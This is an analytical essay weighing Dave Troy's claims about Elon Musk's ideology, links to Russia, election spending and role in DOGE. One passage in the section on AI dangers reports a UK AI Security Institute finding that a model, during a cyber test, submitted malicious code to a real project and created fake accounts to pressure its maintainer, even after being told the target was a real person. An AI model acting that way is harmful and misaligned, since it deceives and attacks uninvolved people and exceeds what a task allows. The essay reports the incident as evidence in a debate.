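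Troy says Bankman-Fried invested in Musk's takeover of Twitter, but the evidence for this is thin. Bankman-Fried owned about $100 million of Twitter shares before the takeover, and Semafor reported in November 2022 that Musk had invited him to keep them when the company went private. Musk denied taking any investment from Bankman-Fried or FTX, and neither was among the backers Musk had disclosed in May.

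Others also connected the purchase with these beliefs. When Twitter's board accepted the offer, Jack Dorsey said he trusted Musk's mission to "extend the light of consciousness". Rowles (2022) collected the mocking replies, including one from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called longtermism and effective altruism a religion that lets billionaires believe they are saving the world.

Musk made the connection himself after the takeover, writing that social media, especially Twitter, had been eroding civilisation, and that nothing else would matter if civilisation collapsed before Mars could sustain itself. This is Troy's best evidence, but Musk wrote it when he already owned Twitter and had good reason to make the purchase sound important. In the private text of March 2022 about buying the company, he had mentioned only free speech.

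Other critics claim more modestly that longtermism excuses what rich people already want to do. The Intercept (2022) joked that it would give Musk a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for anything he did on the way to Mars. Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* treats it as a story technology billionaires tell themselves, and Torres made a similar case in Tech Won't Save Us' *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*. This reading fits the dates better than Troy's because an excuse, unlike a motive, can come after the act. It is also hard to disprove. The best test would be an expensive decision that made sense on longtermist grounds but went against Musk's other interests. Buying Twitter was not one, since no prominent longtermist had argued that it was among the best uses of $44 billion.

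### The quarrel over TESCREAL

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while working with Gebru in late 2022. The letters cover:

- *transhumanism*, the aim of re-engineering human beings through technology
- *extropianism*, a libertarian form of transhumanism
- *singularitarianism*, the expectation of a runaway growth in machine intelligence
- *cosmism*, a vision of intelligence spreading through space
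- *rationalism*, here the community around the website LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism.

Critics mainly object that the label lumps together people who disagree. Many effective altruists buy bed nets and have no interest in digital minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, while the "accelerationist" Gil Verdon wants to speed it up. A person can also accept an argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism.

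Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, replies that he and Gebru never said the seven groups were identical. He says the acronym describes their shared history. He reserves the name "TESCREAList" for people who want to create a posthuman species, a definition that excludes some effective altruists. He argues that Yudkowsky and Verdon both want superintelligence to spread among the stars and differ mainly over whether it must first share human values, which he calls the "narcissism of small differences". He concedes that calling the label a term of abuse isn't entirely inaccurate.

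Torres has a good case about the history, since many of the same people did move between these groups, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked together. The claim that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist" is much weaker. One reader guessed 5 to 10% of adults, and neither that reader nor Torres offered a survey. The differences Torres calls small are also large in politics, because someone who wants to close AI laboratories will support different laws and candidates from someone who wants to speed them up.

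Troy extends the label beyond Torres's definition, which does not mention Russia. Troy calls the seven ideologies "integral to the Eurasianist worldview". Eurasianism is the doctrine that Russia leads a civilisation opposed to the Atlantic West.

### Cosmism and the Kremlin

Torres and Troy even disagree about the origin of the C in TESCREAL, which stands for cosmism. Torres traces it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Troy traces it to Russian cosmism, particularly Nikolai Fyodorov, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky. Goertzel did borrow the name from the Russians, so there is a real connection, but it came through American AI research, not the Kremlin.

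In discussing Musk, Troy relies mostly on Tsiolkovsky. Troy (2024), in *Elon Musk: A Dangerous 'Evolution'*, notes that Musk likes to quote Tsiolkovsky's line that the Earth is humanity's cradle but that we cannot stay in it forever, which is one of the most popular quotations in spaceflight. Tsiolkovsky also derived the rocket equation, which gives the speed a rocket can gain from its exhaust speed and the share of its mass that is fuel. Every rocket engineer uses it, so Musk's work on rockets would be reason enough for him to admire Tsiolkovsky. When Musk described a good future in the 2026 interview, he pointed to the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain Banks.

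Troy makes the bolder claim that Putin announced at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in 2000 that the noosphere "would form the basis of his policy agenda". Putin's text is much more modest. He published a series of newspaper articles before the summit, and according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Diplomacy* they presented Russia as a bridge between East and West and a source of natural resources and technical know-how. The noosphere comes up in a passage on the environment. Myznikova (2023) reports in *Different Ways of Thinking Globally* that Putin called it the "foundation of the concept of sustainable development".

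That was already official language, since a 1996 Russian presidential decree under Boris Yeltsin had equated sustainable development with the arrival of the noosphere. *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept* (Oldfield and Shaw, 2006) also discusses the idea as part of Russian thinking about society and nature. Troy interprets what was a patriotic reference in an article about Asian trade as a programme for government.

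His evidence about Anton Vaino, Putin's chief of staff, is better but still overstated. In 2012 Vaino published an article about a "nooscope", a device that would supposedly monitor the noosphere by recording transactions among people, money and things. The article shows that a senior official took this vocabulary seriously. But Troy calls the nooscope Vaino's "primary accomplishment", although Vaino had spent years running Kremlin protocol and serving as deputy chief of staff before Putin appointed him chief of staff. Troy also dates that appointment to 2017, when it took place in August 2016.

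Musk once called Twitter a "collective cybernetic super-intelligence", which Troy compares with Putin's supposed interest in a conscious planet. The ideas are similar, but to show influence Troy would need a channel between the two men, or some detail that Musk could hardly have found elsewhere. Californians had a closer source, since *Wired* magazine was connecting the internet with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's version of the noosphere in 1995. Cuenca and Caro point out that the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin openly supports Musk, even though thinkers of his kind are in theory hostile to technological solutions. This suggests that Dugin and Musk share enemies more than a philosophy.

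Troy describes the noosphere as a "state change" that would come with great upheaval, and his own warnings can have a similar tone. In August 2022 he warned that an "event" was imminent. Such a warning cannot be proved wrong unless it describes the event and sets a deadline. If nothing happened, the event could still be coming, and almost any later shock, such as the collapse of FTX that November, could be taken for it.

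### Troy on the dangers of AI

Troy's 2023 essay dismisses the fear that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity. He writes that there is "no empirical evidence" that it has any basis in reality, and that the biggest risk from AI "right now" is that alarmists will use that fear to force through sweeping policy reforms.

Troy's main example is Yudkowsky, who he says expects AI to destroy humanity and thinks "we should bomb data centers" to stop it. Yudkowsky does expect AI to destroy humanity, but Troy omits an important condition on the bombing. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike to enforce it. He accepted that this could lead to war between states. The proposal is extreme, but it is for governments to enforce an agreement, while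 Troy's wording suggests a bombing campaign against data centres in general.

The claim about evidence was too strong even in 2023, because researchers had already documented AI systems that exploited loopholes in their goals. By late 2026 it was untenable. That October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it reported no resulting harm.

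The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A system that deceives and attacks a bystander to complete its task is direct evidence for the mechanism the "alarmists" describe. It is still a long way from human extinction, and Troy could still say that nobody has seen a machine try to cause it.

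Troy's suspicion of their motives has held up better, at least for Musk. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, and he set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that by July he was saying xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. A pause would have given him time to catch up. But he had warned about AI for years before he had a company to protect, so both concern about AI and commercial interest may have motivated him.

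By 2026 the sides in the AI debate no longer matched those Troy had described. In March, Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (2026) reported that rival executives saw Musk's habit of pushing past guardrails as a threat. Yet in September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, Musk backed him, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

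Sacks's complaint was close to Troy's 2023 warning about the people he called AI alarmists, whom Musk had now joined on AI policy. Yet in 2022 Troy had placed Sacks and Musk in the same "new world currency" crew and accused Sacks of amplifying Kremlin messaging.

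## The 2024 election, DOGE and after

In October 2024, a month before the US presidential election, Troy returned in *Byline Times* to his 2022 argument that Musk was turning into a "geopolitical propagandist" in common cause with Russia, China and other authoritarian states. He wrote that the hypothesis "now appears to have been borne out".

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and began to intervene in other countries' politics. During that summer's riots in Britain, he called civil war "inevitable" and tried to draw the prime minister, Keir Starmer, into exchanges on X. In Brazil, he fought the Supreme Court over its ban on X, and his satellite service Starlink at first refused to enforce the ban. These events supported part of Troy's account and were harder to reconcile with the view, held by some in 2022, that Musk was a businessman with some odd opinions.

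But this record shows that Musk is a right-wing activist with international reach, not that he is an ally of Putin. Troy's evidence for an alliance is that Musk amplified pro-Russian voices, predicted an American default, promoted Bitcoin and complained about the government's monopoly on violence. Troy thinks it would be "difficult to concoct positions better aligned" with Putin's. But the last three of these positions are common among American libertarians, who hold them for domestic reasons. Troy also describes Starlink as a physical version of the noosphere, but doesn't mention that Ukraine's army was using it against Russia.

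### The reported calls with Putin

Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk and Putin had been in regular contact since late 2022. According to the newspaper's sources, Putin once asked Musk not to activate Starlink over Taiwan, as a favour to China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Kremlin denied regular contact and acknowledged only one earlier call, about space and technology. Musk had said in October 2022 that he had spoken to Putin once, roughly eighteen months earlier, about space.

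If the *Journal* was right, the two men were in direct contact, which Troy's comparison of their ideas had not shown. But nobody has published a record of the calls, and it's hard to tell whether they changed anything Musk did. Starlink's absence from Taiwan, for example, has another explanation in SpaceX's refusal to accept the majority local ownership that Taiwanese law required.

### Money and votes

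Musk's spending is much better documented. Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence*, put his 2024 spending on Trump and other Republicans at more than $291 million. Most of it went through America PAC, a super PAC, which can spend without limit but cannot give money to candidates. Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026) put the group's spending for Trump at more than $260 million. Musk also gave $1 million a day to swing-state voters who signed a petition.

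Trump carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes combined, so a large turnout operation like Musk's could have decided the result, though no study has shown that it did. Musk's later record suggests that his spending doesn't always win elections. In April 2025 he spent heavily on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and his candidate lost. Cameron reports that he gave $216 million to America PAC and $168 million to the main Republican Senate fund for the 2026 midterms, in which Republicans lost both chambers.

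After the 2024 vote, some of Trump's opponents suspected that Musk had helped to hack the count. Troy looked for experts who supported these rumours and reported that he had found none. He deserves credit for this, since the rumours would have suited his thesis. Mesa reports that Musk mocked them after the 2026 defeat, writing "guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time".

### What X did to its users' politics

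Troy has a stronger case that Musk could influence voters through X. Two Australian researchers, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, compared engagement with Musk's posts to engagement with posts from other prominent political accounts in 2024. They looked for a *structural break* (a date on which engagement jumps to a new level) and found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump. Views of his posts then rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238%, more than for the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more likes or reposts.

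The researchers suspected a change to the algorithm but could not inspect it. 13 July was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, so interest in political posts would have risen anyway. Interest in Musk's posts probably rose most, because his endorsement was news. The comparison accounts control for the general rise in interest but not for the additional interest in Musk.

A field experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 gives better evidence because it assigned users' feeds at random. Germain Gauthier and colleagues recruited nearly 5,000 active American users in 2023 and gave them either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several issues. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's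 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. The researchers think this is because people had started following conservative activists while it was on and kept following them. They found no significant effect on which party people identified with, and they did not measure votes.

The result on Zelensky closely fits Troy's concern about Russia, but the experiment does not show that Musk designed the algorithm to have this effect. In a study published in 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter's researchers found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Musk may have strengthened an existing tilt or simply left it in place.

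### "Full strategic control"

Troy's language became stronger after Trump won. In November and December 2024 he wrote of a "hostile takeover" and of Putin's "full strategic control" of the incoming administration. Events in early 2025 partly supported this view. In February the United States voted with Russia against a United Nations resolution on the war in Ukraine, and in March it suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing. But it resumed both within about a week, and in October it imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. An administration under Moscow's full control would not have done that, though one that sympathised with Moscow could have.

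Trump's coalition was also quarrelling before he took office. In December 2024 Musk defended visas for skilled foreign workers against MAGA influencers who wanted fewer of them. Troy discussed the dispute in his "Pure Product" commentary. Musk's companies employ many engineers from abroad, which is enough to explain his position without foreign direction. Trump sided with him. The activist Laura Loomer, one of Musk's opponents, lost her verification badge and her income from X, which showed the power Musk had to punish a critic on a platform he owned.

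### One memo or two?

On 5 February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, Troy posted two anonymous documents about Musk and DOGE. Readers often treat them as one because they share a date, an argument and whole passages, including nearly identical profiles of young DOGE employees. *Capture of U.S. Critical Infrastructure by Neoreactionaries* (2025) is a memo addressed mainly to Congress. *The Imminent Neoreactionary Threat to the American Republic* (2025), which the *Washington Spectator* hosts, is an evidence brief for journalists.

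Their authorship is unconfirmed. Troy (2025), in *The Four Memos Quietly Rocking Washington*, attributed both to an anonymous group formerly connected to neoreaction. The brief credits a "broad, bipartisan, and decentralized network of experts", a description that mentions no past link to neoreaction. The editor's note to Social Policy's reprint of the brief, *The Imminent Neoreactionary Threat to the American Republic*, said one author was "rumored to be Dave Troy". The Nerd Reich's *Memo* recommended the memo, although its writer, who follows this movement closely, did not know who had written it.

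Both documents are accusations by Musk's critics, who quote Curtis Yarvin's published proposals at length and argue that Musk is carrying them out. Neither contains a plan by Musk. Troy also blurred this distinction. The security analyst Malcolm Nance told his followers that one of the documents "is the Silicon Valley Techbro plan to seize infrastructure and power", and Troy replied in his column, "That is correct."

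Yarvin's slogan RAGE stands for "Retire All Government Employees", and the new administration's early actions did resemble it. Within days of the inauguration, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered almost the whole civilian workforce a paid exit. JD Vance, by then vice-president, had cited Yarvin in 2021 while urging Trump to fire mid-level officials and defy the courts.

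The evidence about Musk's own beliefs is thinner. Both documents quote his 2020 remark that government is "the ultimate corporation", a monopoly that usually can't go bankrupt, but this sounds more like a complaint about government than a wish to run one. The brief also cites stronger evidence, his 2024 repost of an anonymous claim that a republic of "high status males" would make the best decisions. But Musk had already cut staff drastically at Twitter and sent its employees an email headed "Fork in the Road", the heading OPM later used, so he could have got the method from his own experience without reading Yarvin.

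The brief and the memo disagree on at least one fact. The brief says Musk halted Ukrainian drone attacks at a critical moment, while the memo says he declined a request to extend Starlink to Crimea, the version his biographer Walter Isaacson adopted after correcting his book. The brief also states flatly that Russian oligarchs finance Musk's companies, which goes well beyond the 8VC connection among X's shareholders.

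### Was DOGE a coup?

The brief defines a coup in four parts:

1. Unelected actors rapidly seize state power.
2. They do it by seizing critical government infrastructure.
3. They use that infrastructure to stop legitimate officials from resisting.
4. They remake the political rules in a way that democratic processes cannot easily check or undo.

The paper argues that this happened in early 2025, with databases and payment systems in place of palaces and television stations. It concedes that Trump had invited Musk in and that nobody used violence.

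This concession weakens the first part of the case. DOGE moved fast, but it worked under an executive order, and presidents routinely give power to unelected people. The better objection is that Musk used the power of a senior official without Senate confirmation. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that he had probably violated the Constitution in this way while closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID). An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, partly because it thought officials with proper authority had approved the decisions.

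The second part depends on what DOGE could do inside the systems. The Treasury's system pays out more than $6 trillion a year, and the department's top career official, David Lebryk, left after resisting DOGE's request for access. According to the brief, a 25-year-old DOGE employee, Marko Elez, could alter the payment code, and DOGE staff had reportedly already done so. Treasury officials later told a court that they had mistakenly given Elez the power to change one database, for about a day, and had found no unauthorised changes. They also disclosed that he had emailed personal information outside the department, against its rules.

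A New York judge blocked DOGE's access at the Treasury in February 2025 and faulted the department for its haste, then relaxed the order after staff were trained and vetted. In June, another New York judge found that OPM, which holds the records of millions of current and former employees, had broken the law and bypassed its own cybersecurity practices when it let DOGE in. But in August an appeals court in Virginia sided with the government in a similar case covering both agencies. The courts disagreed about the law, and their findings support the description "reckless and possibly illegal access" much better than "seizure".

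The brief gives one strong example for the third part. The administration put USAID security officials on leave after they tried to keep DOGE staff away from classified material. Musk also boasted of stopping payments to a Lutheran charity. The brief's larger warning was that DOGE would use personal data for blackmail, but no court has found that it did. A disclosure in January 2026 came closest to this, when the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency had seen no evidence that its data reached the group.

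The fourth part failed its clearest test, the November 2026 election. The brief warned that Americans had to halt the takeover "if we are to have elections and a legislature", but the country voted and the side that Musk had financed lost. Some of DOGE's work will still be hard to undo, because a new Congress cannot quickly rebuild USAID or rehire experts who have found other jobs. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, also found in 2025 that agencies had unlawfully withheld money for electric vehicle chargers and for Head Start, a preschool programme. This seriously damaged Congress's control of spending, though DOGE's access to computers was only one part of the damage.

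### Musk against Trump

The memo's central forecast was that, if nobody intervened, Trump would "no longer be steering government policy" and Musk would be steering it instead. The memo also suggested that Trump might already be Musk's hostage. Byline Times' *Silicon Valley Whistleblowers Warn Elon Musk 'Hijacking' Republicans to Control Entire US* (2025) reported the forecast without testing it against any other account of the two men's relationship.

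Events went the other way within four months. Musk lost a fight with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should run the tax agency, and he left his post at the end of May. He then attacked Trump's spending bill as "debt slavery" and promised a new party to punish its supporters. According to Fortune (2025), Trump threatened to deport him and cut off his companies' federal money, and Congress passed the bill despite Musk's opposition. If Musk had held the government's payment system as a weapon, he would have had reason to use it then. Fortune (2025) also reported that Bessent told CNN the public liked what DOGE stood for but polls showed Musk was unpopular.

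In the memo's defense, judges and rivals in the cabinet did intervene, so its condition was never met. But it had described a president who might already be captive, and a captive president could not have dismissed Musk so easily. The memo also warned that Musk might acquire TikTok. In January 2026 TikTok's American business went instead to a group of investors that included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison had helped finance the Twitter purchase.

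A narrower version of the warning has held up better. ProPublica's *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew* found that people from Musk's companies and young recruits kept taking authority from career staff after he left. So his influence over agencies outlasted his influence over the president, at least for a while. In November 2025 the head of OPM said DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

### Other reasons for the move right

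Business interest explains much of this without any theory of worldviews. According to the brief, Musk's companies held at least $15 billion in government contracts. Troy promoted a guide to DOGE whose signatories, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, suggested that federal data could help Musk train AI and build payments into X. Cohen (2025) distinguishes tech oligarchs' approach to regulatory capture from the ordinary kind, and Atal, Schindler and colleagues connect the oligarchs' global power to their control of infrastructure. Neither argument depends on Musk being a neoreactionary. But if Musk had acted only for commercial reasons, he would probably not have picked a public fight with a president who could cancel his contracts, or financed a cause that drove away many of Tesla's customers.

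Musk's resentment of regulators fits the timing better as a motive. He fought California officials over Covid closures in 2020, and the White House left Tesla out of an electric car event in 2021. The Federal Communications Commission then refused Starlink a subsidy of about $885 million, and in September 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over its launches. DOGE gave him a chance to cut back agencies he blamed for years of delay. That resentment explains his interest in bureaucracy, but not his posts about British riots.

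Troy dismisses the idea that Musk was simply "radicalised by his own platform", because he thinks the roots are much deeper. Yet he provides some of the best evidence for it. In the same October 2024 article, he describes friends who rarely question Musk and followers who "mirror back" whatever he posts, perhaps leaving him with the impression that everyone agrees. Someone who spends hours a day with such an audience could easily drift towards its opinions. This would explain Musk's foreign interventions and increasingly harsh posts, though his grievances could also have contributed. It also makes his reversals less surprising, since he may drop views he took from his followers when they turn on him, as they did over visas and later over the spending bill.

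Little of Troy's writing about Musk since mid-2025 is easy to find, although he kept his newsletter going. In the interview with Galen, recorded in spring 2025, Troy noted that Musk and Sacks were "actually part of the government right now" and argued that the PayPal circle had "been able to punch above their weight" by imposing its worldview on others. It is unclear how he would explain Musk's departure and Trump's ability to do without him.
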